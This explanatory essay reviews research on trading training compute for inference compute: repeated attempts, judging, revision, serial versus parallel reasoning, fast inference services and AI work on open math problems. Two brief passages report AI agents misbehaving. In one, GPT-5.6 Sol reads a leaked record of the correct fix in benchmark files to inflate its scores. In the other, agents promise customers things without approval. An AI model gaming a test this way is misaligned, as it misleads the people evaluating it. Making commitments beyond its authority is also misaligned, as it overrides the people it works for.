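Doubling training compute and halving inference compute, or the reverse, would leave performance unchanged. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses this tradeoff to work out how a developer should divide its compute between the two. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit on training and 100 on answering users. Using 10 on each would give the same performance, because the product is still 100, but would reduce the total from 101 units to 20.

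The product is a simplification, as Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates for particular techniques show. These are the largest trades they thought possible:

| Technique | Cut in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, as in board games | 40 times | 40 times |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times |

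Repeated attempts can replace much more training when answers are easy to check, for example when a computer can test whether a program works. Even then, cutting training compute by a factor of a thousand takes a millionfold increase in inference compute. When answers are hard to check, repeated attempts can make up for at most a tenfold cut in training compute.

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that cutting either training or inference compute tenfold would require increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. Jones found that 15 times more search made up for 10 times less training in Hex, which fits this well. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar range, with ten times more inference often improving performance as much as three to ten times more training.

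No such rate can hold everywhere, because if performance depended only on the product, an almost untrained model could solve anything with enough attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, the trade works only within a limited range, often a few factors of ten.

### Training a model for repeated attempts

Snell and colleagues compared existing models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how developers should train a model they know will get many attempts. The usual guide, the Chinchilla rule, recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. It is meant to produce the best model for a given amount of training compute, and doesn't consider the compute needed to use the model.

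A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so a fixed inference budget allows more attempts. Training it on more text reduces the loss in quality that comes from its smaller size. Roberts and colleagues tested this with 106 versions of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

In LAMBADA, one of their tests, the model has to predict the last word of a passage. The table compares two models with the same training budget and the same inference budget. Its middle columns follow from the compute formulas. Coverage is the share of questions with at least one correct attempt.

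| Parameters | Training tokens | Attempts per question | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 455 million | 9 billion | about 2 | 27.3% |
| 37 million | 115 billion | about 27 | 49.9% |

The larger model was trained according to the Chinchilla rule, while the smaller one was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. Small models with long training did better on all eight tasks in the study, and they kept an advantage after further training on three of them. Roberts and colleagues recommend training a smaller model for longer whenever repeated attempts are planned.

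All these models are tiny by current standards, and the tasks are simple. Coverage also counts a question as solved even if only one of 27 guesses is right, and a user would still have to recognise which one.

### Five cheap models against Claude Opus 5.5

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, compared current models in October and measured the cost in dollars. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks: 60 competition math problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line jobs. They fixed the set of tasks before testing, so they couldn't pick ones where extra attempts helped.

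Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered each task once. Five low-cost models answered once and then tried again with up to two or four times the token allowance. On mathematics and programming, the extra allowance paid for one of three methods:

- Two attempts, with a simple rule to choose between them. In programming, the rule kept the program that passed more of the public examples, which are sample inputs and outputs printed with the problem. In mathematics it was a majority vote, with ties going to the first answer.
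- Three attempts, after which the same model read all of them and chose one.
- One attempt, which the model criticised and then revised if it found a fault.

Yang and colleagues counted the cost of every model call, including calls that judged or criticised answers. The best of the five was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The table shows its best result with extra computation, with the average cost per task in brackets.

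| Tasks | Flash, once | Flash, extra computation | Opus 5.5, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76.7% ($0.051) | 86.7% ($0.176) | 95.0% ($0.103) |
| Programming | 99.0% ($0.013) | 99.0% ($0.027) | 93.0% ($0.028) |
| App workflows | 48.7% ($0.020) | 51.2% ($0.020) | 92.5% ($0.097) |
| Command line | 10.0% ($0.307) | 10.0% ($0.363) | 43.3% ($1.930) |

In mathematics, three attempts and a judge raised Flash from 46 problems to 52, closing just over half the gap to Opus, which solved 57. Flash still solved every problem it had solved in one attempt. A result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which is weak evidence given that Yang and colleagues made 44 such comparisons. Averaged over the five models, the gain in mathematics was 4.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.7.

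Flash costs $1.20 per million output tokens and Opus costs $20, but Flash's best result in mathematics cost more because Flash wrote far more tokens. A single answer cost the equivalent of about 42,000 output tokens from Flash and about 5,000 from Opus. With three attempts and a judge, Flash wrote more than 25 times as much as Opus and still solved fewer problems.

These costs use DeepSeek's peak price. At the off-peak price, which is about half as much, Flash's best result costs $0.088 per problem, less than Opus, so which model is cheaper depends on the time of day. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly, so any comparison in dollars soon goes out of date, though the gap in accuracy doesn't depend on the price.

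In programming, Flash was already ahead of Opus after one attempt, and more attempts could barely improve its score. It led because the test machine lacked numpy, a common mathematics library. Six of Opus's seven failed programs used numpy, and all six worked once Yang and colleagues installed it. With that correction, both models score 99%, and Flash costs less than half as much.

The other cheap models improved more in programming. GLM-5 rose from 66% to 81% with two attempts, at $0.212 per problem. But Flash scored 99% in a single attempt for about a sixteenth of that price, so switching to Flash helped far more than a second attempt did.

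### Finding a correct answer and choosing it

When a model makes several attempts and submits one, two things have to go right:

success rate = coverage × chance of choosing a correct attempt when there is one

For Flash in mathematics, at least one of the three attempts was correct on 54 of 60 problems, and the judge chose correctly on 52 of those 54:

90.0% × 96.3% = 86.7%

A perfect judge would have recovered only two more problems for Flash and raised its score to 90%, still below the 95% that Opus reached in one attempt. The rest of the gap comes from problems that Flash got wrong in all three attempts.

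If Flash had had the same 76.7% chance on every problem, three independent attempts would have covered

1 − 0.233³ = 98.7%

or about 59 problems. It covered only 54 because its failures were concentrated on a few hard ones. Opus missed three problems in total, so it must have solved at least three of the six that defeated Flash every time. Three attempts can't show whether Flash had no chance on those six or just a small one.

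Qwen3-Next, another of the cheap models, had the opposite problem. Its three attempts included a correct answer on 38 problems, up from the 31 it solved when answering once. Its judge then chose a wrong answer on eight of them:

63.3% × 78.9% = 50.0%

The model ended with 30 correct answers, one fewer than before, at more than three times the cost. The extra attempts had produced more correct solutions, but the model failed to identify them.

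Selecting a correct attempt is much easier with an outside check. In programming, 98 of the saved sets of attempts contained both correct and incorrect programs. When the models judged the attempts themselves, they submitted a correct program for 61 of these sets, compared with 94 when the public examples were used to choose. Mathematics problems have no public examples, and the models' judging was only slightly better than a majority vote among the same three answers (185 correct submissions against 182).

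### When revising an answer helps

Revision can fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are correct, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *d* the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *d*

This is positive only if

*p* < *r* / (*r* + *d*)

Suppose a model fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its correct ones. Revision then helps only if its first answers are less than 80% correct, since 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80. A model that starts at 70% gains 2.5 points:

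0.30 × 0.20 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.025

A model that starts at 90% loses 2.5 points when it revises at the same rates, because it has few wrong answers to fix and many correct ones that revision can make wrong. A stronger model therefore has to change a smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones for revision to help.

In mathematics, Flash fixed 2 of its 14 wrong answers and kept all 46 correct ones, which raised its accuracy from 76.7% to 80.0%. One of the two fixes replaced an answer that had been cut off at the token limit, so only the other was a real correction. Qwen3-Next fixed none of its 29 wrong answers and changed 1 of its 31 correct answers to a wrong one.

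These counts are too small to show whether revision helps Flash in general. If revision made 6% of Flash's correct answers wrong, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no such errors among 46 correct answers. At that rate, and if revision fixed 2 in 14 wrong answers, it would help only when initial accuracy was below about 70%, and Flash starts above that.

### How missing answers turned a gain into a loss

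Giving the models three attempts and a judge seemed to make them worse at programming. The five models, each given 100 problems, solved a combined 419 of 500 when they answered once and 376 with the extra attempts, a drop of 8.6 percentage points.

Bad judgement explains only a small part of this. In 64 cases the models had written a correct program, but the process returned no valid choice, so the software submitted nothing. In another 17, the judge chose wrongly.

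Yang and colleagues replayed the saved attempts with a simple fallback. If the judge gave no usable answer, the software submitted the first program that wasn't empty. The total rose to 437, which turned the 8.6-point loss into a 3.6-point gain. The models had written the same programs in both cases, so the whole difference of 61 problems came from the software around them. Flash's count rose from 96 correct programs to 99, the same number it had solved in one attempt.

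Choosing attempts by the public examples did even better, with 453 correct programs, and it cost 12% to 49% less because no model had to judge them. Yang and colleagues ran these comparisons on saved attempts after the main experiment, so the selection rules still need to be tested on new problems. The comparisons do show that extra computation can give poor results because of how the software handles failures, even when the attempts are good.

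### Tasks that a model cannot restart

An agent that has sent a message or deleted a file can't discard the attempt and start over, so on the app workflows and command-line jobs, Yang and colleagues had each model draft two or four plans, choose one and carry it out once. In a separate test, the model reviewed its progress after every two steps.

Flash completed 78 of the 160 workflows without extra planning and 82 when it chose between two plans. Opus completed 148, so choosing between two plans narrowed the gap from 70 workflows to 66. Regular reviews reduced Flash's total to 55, a loss that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

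For some models, these tests provide little evidence about the value of planning. With two plans to choose from, GPT-OSS-120B failed at the planning or selection stage on 117 of 160 workflows, and MiniMax M2.5 failed on 159. In many of these failures, the plan was missing or the choice was in the wrong format, so the model never carried out a plan.

Flash completed 3 of 30 command-line jobs and Opus completed 13. Flash still completed only 3 when the token and call limits, which had stopped 13 of its attempts, were four times as high. With only 30 jobs, each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small benefit. The models also ran each task only once per method, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary from run to run.

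Other research suggests that the weak results for agents aren't limited to SELF-POT. Yang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which more reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

### Much larger budgets

Four times the allowance is small next to the 16 to 258 times in Snell and colleagues' comparison. More attempts would probably have raised Flash's coverage, but choosing among them gets harder. In a small pilot for SELF-POT, a model made eight attempts at each of seven hard problems. Coverage rose with every attempt, but the accuracy of a majority vote peaked at four attempts.

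In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) explain mathematically why more attempts can eventually do harm. They analysed a simple prediction problem in which a judge scores each attempt and tends to choose those with the highest scores. More attempts keep reducing the error if the judge's standards are close to the truth, but if they are far from it, the error falls at first and then rises. Halder and Pehlevan also found that performance peaked at a certain number of attempts when small language models solved school mathematics problems and another model judged their answers.

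Suppose, for example, that one attempt in a thousand contains a mistake that the judge scores higher than any correct answer. The chance that the judge picks such an attempt is about 1% with 10 attempts and 63% with 1,000. With 1,000 attempts, almost every solvable problem has a correct answer among them, but the judge usually doesn't select it.

The widest range of budgets comes from Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which collects the published benchmark scores of many models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models with about 10²⁵ operations of training needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70%. Models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the increase as 1.4 factors of ten, which would be 25 times, but the token counts imply 14.)

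This supports Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb and shows that a large enough budget can make up for a tenfold difference in training, at least for that score. But scores levelled off as token budgets grew, and models with more training scored higher at any budget. A fourfold limit therefore can't be the only reason that Flash stayed behind Opus in mathematics, although a larger budget might have narrowed the gap.

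The models in this collection differ in age, design and training, which makes the exchange rate uncertain. Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger one was trained with about nine times as much compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token, but on tau2-bench, an easier test for agents, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to benefit more on harder benchmarks, as stronger students did from extra time on the SAT.

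## One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

Sequential scaling uses extra computation on one chain of reasoning, in which later steps build on earlier ones. Parallel scaling uses it on independent attempts and then picks one answer. Serial speed matters only for sequential scaling, because independent attempts can run on separate machines at the same time.

Competitive programming is a good place to compare the two because a computer can check every answer. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company ByteDance made this comparison in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, using 456 hard problems from contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

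### What a doubling of reasoning buys

Zhang and colleagues started with Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model with 36 billion parameters, and improved it by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts many problems, and the computer adjusts its parameters to make successful reasoning more likely. As training went on, the model wrote more and more reasoning tokens, the tokens it produces while working towards an answer. Its accuracy followed an approximately log-linear trend:

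accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₂(average reasoning tokens)

Each doubling of the tokens therefore came with the same gain, *b*. Zhang and colleagues don't give a figure for *b*, but we can estimate it from the two ends of the trend. The model solved about 20% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 33% once it was writing about 70,000 tokens per problem. If it began at about 20,000 tokens, where their curve starts, then

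*b* ≈ (33 − 20) / log₂(70,000 / 20,000) ≈ 7 percentage points

At that rate, going from 33% to 47% would take four times as many tokens. But each data point on the line comes from a different version of the model, and the later versions were better trained and also used more tokens. The gain of 7 percentage points per doubling therefore reflects both more steps and better steps.

A change in training shows the value of better steps more clearly. Before teaching the model to write solutions, Zhang and colleagues taught it to judge them. The model read a problem and a candidate program, traced what the program would do, looked for inputs that would break it, and gave a verdict. After the same training in writing solutions, it reached 38% instead of 33% with a similar number of tokens. On the estimated trend, those five points would otherwise have required about 1.6 times as many tokens (2^(5/7)).

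Training the model to judge made it more reliable but doesn't seem to have enabled it to solve new problems. Right after this training, it solved 26% of problems in one attempt, compared with 20% for the starting model. With 256 attempts at each problem, both models solved 57% to 59% of problems at least once. Training in writing solutions raised that figure to 73%. Running the starting model 256 times as fast, with a perfect checker to pick out correct solutions, would therefore make up for its lack of training in judging but not for its lack of training in writing.

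### Writing, checking and revising

Long reasoning is expensive because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length roughly quadruples this part of the work. At an average of 100,000 tokens, a single training step took about four hours on 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided longer work into rounds:

1. The model writes a program.
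2. It checks the program eight separate times, giving a verdict and reasons each time.
3. If all eight verdicts are favourable, the work stops. Otherwise, the system picks one unfavourable verdict at random, and the model revises the program in light of it.
4. After at most 16 rounds, the system submits the program with the most favourable verdicts.

The table shows how accuracy rose with the number of tokens. The last column gives the gain in accuracy per doubling of tokens. This gain is measured from a single attempt for the two methods at 160,000 tokens, and from the row above for each of the last two rows.

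| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60,000 | 34% | |
| Independent attempts | 160,000 | 45% | 8 |
| One chain of revisions | 160,000 | 49% | 11 |
| One chain of revisions | 500,000 | 55% | 4 |
| Sixteen chains of revisions | 7.6 million | 61% | 1.5 |

(A single attempt scored 34% here rather than 38% because this version of the model was trained on the whole cycle of writing, checking and revising.)

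Revision did better than independent attempts at every budget, because the model could correct a particular mistake instead of starting again. At 160,000 tokens, it solved about 18 more of the 456 problems, a lead of four percentage points. But independent attempts finish sooner. They can all run at once, so the user waits about as long as for one attempt and one check, while each revision has to wait for the previous round. Someone with plenty of machines and a tight deadline might reasonably choose independent attempts despite the lower score.

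A single chain stopped improving at about 500,000 tokens, and the remaining gain came from running 16 chains in parallel. The full system used about 127 times as many tokens as one attempt and scored 27 points higher. It also outscored OpenAI's GPT-5, which got 46% in one attempt at high effort. Each chain averaged about 475,000 tokens, so with enough machines the wait would depend on the slowest chain rather than the total of 7.6 million tokens.

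Even the independent attempts were long chains of about 60,000 tokens each. The comparison shows that extending a long chain can be better than starting another one, but it doesn't show how well many very short chains would do.

### Problems that must be solved in order

Some problems suit parallel work. One person adding up 1,024 numbers has to do 1,023 additions. With 512 people, each can add one pair, then half of them can add the results in pairs, and so on. They finish in ten rounds.

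Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, give the example of Rule 110, a pattern that starts with a row of black and white cells. Eight rules set the colour of each cell in the next row from the three cells above it. The only known general method for finding the colour of a cell in row 1,000 is to work down through the rows. Extra helpers can fill in each row faster, but they can't start row 500 until row 499 is finished.

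Liu and colleagues define this difference by the size and depth of the network needed to solve a problem. Depth is the number of stages that have to run one after another, and width is the number of operations that can run side by side. For an input of size *N*, a problem is parallel if a network can solve it with

- width at most a fixed power of *N*, and
- depth at most a fixed power of log *N*.

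A problem is inherently serial if no good parallel method exists for it. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently are inherently serial, but nobody has proved this for even one. Predicting Rule 110 is among the hardest efficiently solvable problems to parallelize, because a good parallel method for it would yield one for all the others.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential stages before it produces a token. If a 60-layer model has to answer immediately, no result can pass through more than 60 stages, however wide the layers are. If the model writes down an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the first layer and the next token can build on it. With 10,000 tokens of working, a result can pass through as many as 600,000 stages. Written steps therefore let a fixed-depth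 network carry out long sequential computations that extra width can't replace at any practical size.

The hypothesis itself is broader. Liu and colleagues propose that for many important tasks, including reasoning, planning and simulating physical systems, more parallel computation won't be enough and progress will require more serial steps. They state several limits:

- A problem can be inherently serial in general even though most of the cases that come up in practice have a parallel solution.
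- A parallel method may give an approximate answer that is good enough.
- On some harder problems, the sheer amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than the order of the steps.

The theory also doesn't establish that contest problems are inherently serial, so it can't by itself explain the ByteDance result. It also leaves out mistakes. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and any mistake is fatal, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time (0.999^1000). At 99.99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A faster machine with 99.9% accuracy per step would finish the chain sooner but still have a 37% chance of success. The saved time would help only if the machine could tell when to try again.

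Counting tokens also misses more of a model's serial steps than it used to. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) describes OpenAI's model as "lightly looped", which presumably means that some layers run more than once for each token. Repeating layers adds serial steps without adding tokens.

### Chains that keep returning to the same answer

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found the opposite of the ByteDance result. The researchers had existing models either answer a question several times independently or look at their earlier answers and try again. For the same number of answers, independent attempts did better in both contest mathematics and programming.

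They tested three possible causes of the gap. Selecting answers the same way for both methods narrowed the gap in programming but did not close it. Longer prompts were not the cause, since Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of programming problems with a normal prompt and 63.2% with about 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before the question.

The main difference was that models explored less after seeing their own answers. They wrote much less new reasoning, sometimes fewer than 2,000 tokens on average, and often changed little. In one example, Qwen3-14B made the same false assumption in its seventh and eighth solutions and answered 147 both times. The correct answer was 735.

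The later answers involved less reasoning, so matching the number of answers gave the independent attempts more computation. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of tokens instead, which is a fairer test of revision. Their model had also been trained to revise, while Gu and colleagues used models without further training and mostly gave them a general instruction such as "Please re-answer."

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, measured how often models get stuck when they build on earlier answers. They tested three ways of doing this, using three models and three sets of mathematics problems and games. In 53.8% of runs, the model settled within four steps on a group of similar answers that it then rarely left. They call such a group an attractor.

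Settling on an answer is harmless if the answer is right. To find out how often it was wrong, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question. At least 7.7% of the attractors contained only wrong answers even though another run had settled on a correct one. They estimate that escaping these attractors would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

Switching at random between different models reduced the share of runs that got stuck early by 21.2 percentage points. Runs with switching also found correct answers to a larger share of problems than independent attempts did, by 3.3 points. Two of the three models were much weaker than the main one, so they seem to have helped by making different mistakes. But switching also led runs to abandon correct answers, and final accuracy rose by only about 2 points, even after Rance and colleagues adjusted the mix to limit these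 losses. They did not test the strongest current models.

Small models can break down when they are made to keep reasoning. Researchers can make a model continue by replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "Wait". Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this repeatedly in *Thinking Long, but Short*, using models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the models began to repeat themselves. Accuracy was higher and much more stable when the software kept only the question, the first stretch of reasoning and the shortest of the later ones in the model's context. Long stretches often come from a model having trouble with an earlier mistake, so removing them may keep it from building on that mistake.

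### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which more reasoning makes some models worse. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant mathematics, then a question about how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning it kept trying to use the irrelevant numbers, and its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%.

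The researchers measured the effect of length in two ways. In some tests, they instructed the model to use more or fewer tokens. In others, they collected five answers to the same question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. The second method showed some of the largest drops in accuracy, including a fall from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1 with five distractions.

A model may write more when it has already gone wrong, so those large drops don't show that extra tokens caused the mistakes. A grandmaster's slow moves are worse than quick ones for a similar reason. When Gema and colleagues told OpenAI's o3-mini to reason for longer, it did better on logic puzzles, but when it chose its own length, its longer answers were less accurate. The result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence of harm, because its accuracy fell with longer reasoning even when they set the budget.

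Gema and colleagues found no such drop on standard arithmetic tests, so this harm is far from universal. When predicting students' grades, some models relied on irrelevant details after longer reasoning, but giving them a few solved examples largely corrected this.

Training can also turn the harm from longer reasoning into a benefit. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made an untrained model's accuracy collapse on questions about sound. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 77.1%, at only 35 to 40 tokens.

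### More effort for agents

Yang and colleagues cited a finding from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) that more effort failed to improve agents' accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations. Those 21 include ties as well as losses, and accuracy rose in the other 15. If effort made no difference and ties were rare, accuracy would still fail to improve in about 18 of the 36, so the count is weak evidence that more effort lowers accuracy.

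The extra effort was also small. For the three Anthropic models among the four, "high" effort meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, about a fifteenth of what ByteDance's model used in a single attempt. All four models are now more than a year old.

In a newer study, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models at several effort settings and found larger benefits. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some tasks at high effort that they had solved at low effort. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra-high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. Each task ran only once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggest that such reversals are about as common as expected by chance.

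Some of the apparent gains came from looking up the answer. In one programming benchmark, the files contained a record of past changes, including the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the record and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

Higher effort also cost up to 42 times as much on tasks that every setting could solve. Sun and colleagues got better value by starting at the lowest effort and raising it only when a check showed the answer was wrong. This did at least as well as always using the highest setting, but it requires a reliable check, which many tasks don't have.

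More effort can help agents a lot when a task requires a long search. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test where agents must find a working sequence of actions, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 11 of 20 episodes at low effort and all 20 at high effort. In a harder version, it completed 2 at low effort and 18 at high effort.

The benefit of higher effort also depends on what the agent has to do. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated day at work among colleagues. Higher effort led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back, such as promising a customer something without approval. An agent that doesn't recognise that a decision belongs to someone else can use its extra reasoning to improve the wording of a promise it shouldn't make.

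### Why ByteDance's chains kept improving

A longer chain may help only when later steps add information the earlier ones lacked, which would explain these results. In ByteDance's system, each revision began with a specific criticism from a model that had been trained to recognise faulty programs and, after training, was right about 89% of the time. A model given only its old answer and an instruction to try again gets no new evidence that the answer is wrong.

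The quality of the checks still limited the system. In a test with eight independent attempts and no revision, the system wrote at least one correct program for about 54% of problems. It submitted a correct one for 43% when it checked each program once and 48% when it checked each eight times. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the model's limited ability to judge programs, which more checks of the same kind could only partly overcome.

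Counting the fruit doesn't require a long chain of reasoning, so extra steps can't improve a correct answer and may make it wrong. Extra steps can help much more on contest problems, where the first program is usually wrong. The revisions by Yang and colleagues' models showed the same pattern, with much more room for improvement when few answers were already correct.

### How fast models write in 2026

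In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. The service uses chips from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, writing for Cerebras, compared it with two Anthropic models. Dividing 750 by the ratios in these announcements gives rough speeds for the other services:

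| Model and service | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 |

A model's parameters have to move from memory to the processor each time it generates a token, and on ordinary chips this movement often takes longer than the arithmetic. Cerebras's design speeds up the movement by keeping much more memory on the chip.

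Models can also run faster without specialised chips. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that the newer GPT-6 Astra runs up to eight times faster than standard on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which many companies use for AI. Smaller gains are widely available. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs Claude Opus 5.5 at up to 2.5 times the usual speed for a higher price, and OpenAI's *Fast mode* charges twice the standard rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

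If ByteDance's model wrote at the two speeds of GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt of 60,000 tokens would take about 19 minutes at 54 tokens per second and 80 seconds at 750. With a 19-minute deadline, the faster version could write more than 800,000 tokens, enough for a chain of revisions to reach its accuracy limit. Being 14 times faster would therefore raise accuracy from 34% to about 55%. Any further increase in speed would add little unless the system also ran more chains.

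Agents gain less because they also wait for tools. claudefa.st, a website about Anthropic's models, points out that fast mode doesn't shorten the time spent running tools or the wait for the first token. If an agent spends 60% of its time writing, Amdahl's law says that writing 14 times faster finishes the job only

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/14) ≈ 2.3 times sooner

### Does faster service change the answers?

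Anthropic describes fast mode as the same model with "no change to intelligence or capabilities", and Er says that Ultrafast does not compromise quality. If both claims are true, these services only deliver answers sooner, and a user who asks one question with no deadline gets the same quality at either speed.

These statements come from companies selling the service. The best-known test compares two different models, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol answers as well on Ultrafast as it does at standard speed. The technology site tbreak reports that Sol on Ultrafast answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy.

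A proper check would run the same model at both speeds, on the same questions and with the same effort setting. It would need many questions, because models choose tokens partly at random, so their answers vary even at one speed. One reason to check is that providers can make a model cheaper and faster by storing its parameters with less precision, which can slightly change its answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's parameters without notice, and that one service could by default supply versions with different precision under the same name.

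A model can also finish sooner by taking fewer steps. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its newest models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

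## Long research tasks and open mathematical problems

A research project can last for days or years, so a faster thinker has time to try many more ideas. The extra time helps only if the thinker can keep making progress.

### Human experts and AI agents with equal time

In 2024 the nonprofit METR, which tests what AI systems can do, gave human experts and AI agents the same seven research tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a training program run faster without changing its results. Wijk, Lin and colleagues describe the experiment in *RE-Bench* (2024). The starting code scored 0, and a strong solution written in advance scored 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

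| Total time per task | Score of the best agents |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 times the human score |
| 8 hours | slightly below the human score |
| 32 hours | half the human score |

The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. This gave them a large lead at two hours, when many people were probably still getting to know the code. Human scores then rose more steeply, and by eight hours the experts had made up a fourfold gap. Agents gained less than people from each extra hour, so making them faster would have helped relatively little. An agent running four times as fast can at best do in two hours what it used to do in eight.

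In the 32-hour comparison, both the experts and the agents used parallel scaling. No expert worked for 32 hours, so the human score at that budget is the best of several eight-hour attempts. The agents also divided their time among shorter runs and kept the best result. Only the rise in the human score between two and eight hours shows what people gained by continuing the same piece of work.

The best agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, both from 2024, so the crossover at about eight hours is weak evidence about current agents. Newer benchmarks use more realistic research tasks. *ARE-bench* (2026) takes its tasks from the sessions and workspaces of real researchers, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses open scientific problems. Developers have also announced how long their models worked on open mathematical problems, but these figures don't come from controlled experiments.

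### One set of problems and a model in training

The fairest way to measure a gain in quality is to give a better model and a worse one the same problems. First Proof, a February 2026 challenge, comes close to this. A group of mathematicians posted ten questions from their research whose answers they had not yet published. According to the technology magazine The Sociable, the organisers found that models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts reviewed them. Running the same models faster would have produced the proofs sooner without correcting the errors in the other eight.

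OpenAI tried the problems on a model that was still in training. In OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, a researcher recalls that the model could already solve two of them. OpenAI estimates that the model solved at least three more as training continued. Training therefore seems to have raised the count from two to at least five within days.

Even here, better thinking and longer thinking are hard to separate. ByteDance's model wrote more tokens as its training progressed, and OpenAI's may have done the same. The researcher also says the training aimed to produce a model that could "think continuously for many hours and remain highly confident in its conclusions". A model that makes fewer fatal mistakes per step can use longer chains, so an improvement in the quality of its thinking appears as a greater benefit from thinking longer.

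The count is also uncertain. The Sociable reports that OpenAI's models worked alongside expert mathematicians for a week, although the rules barred human mathematical ideas. It also reports that mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of six proofs.

### About 4,000 problems and three hours of thinking

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 open problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

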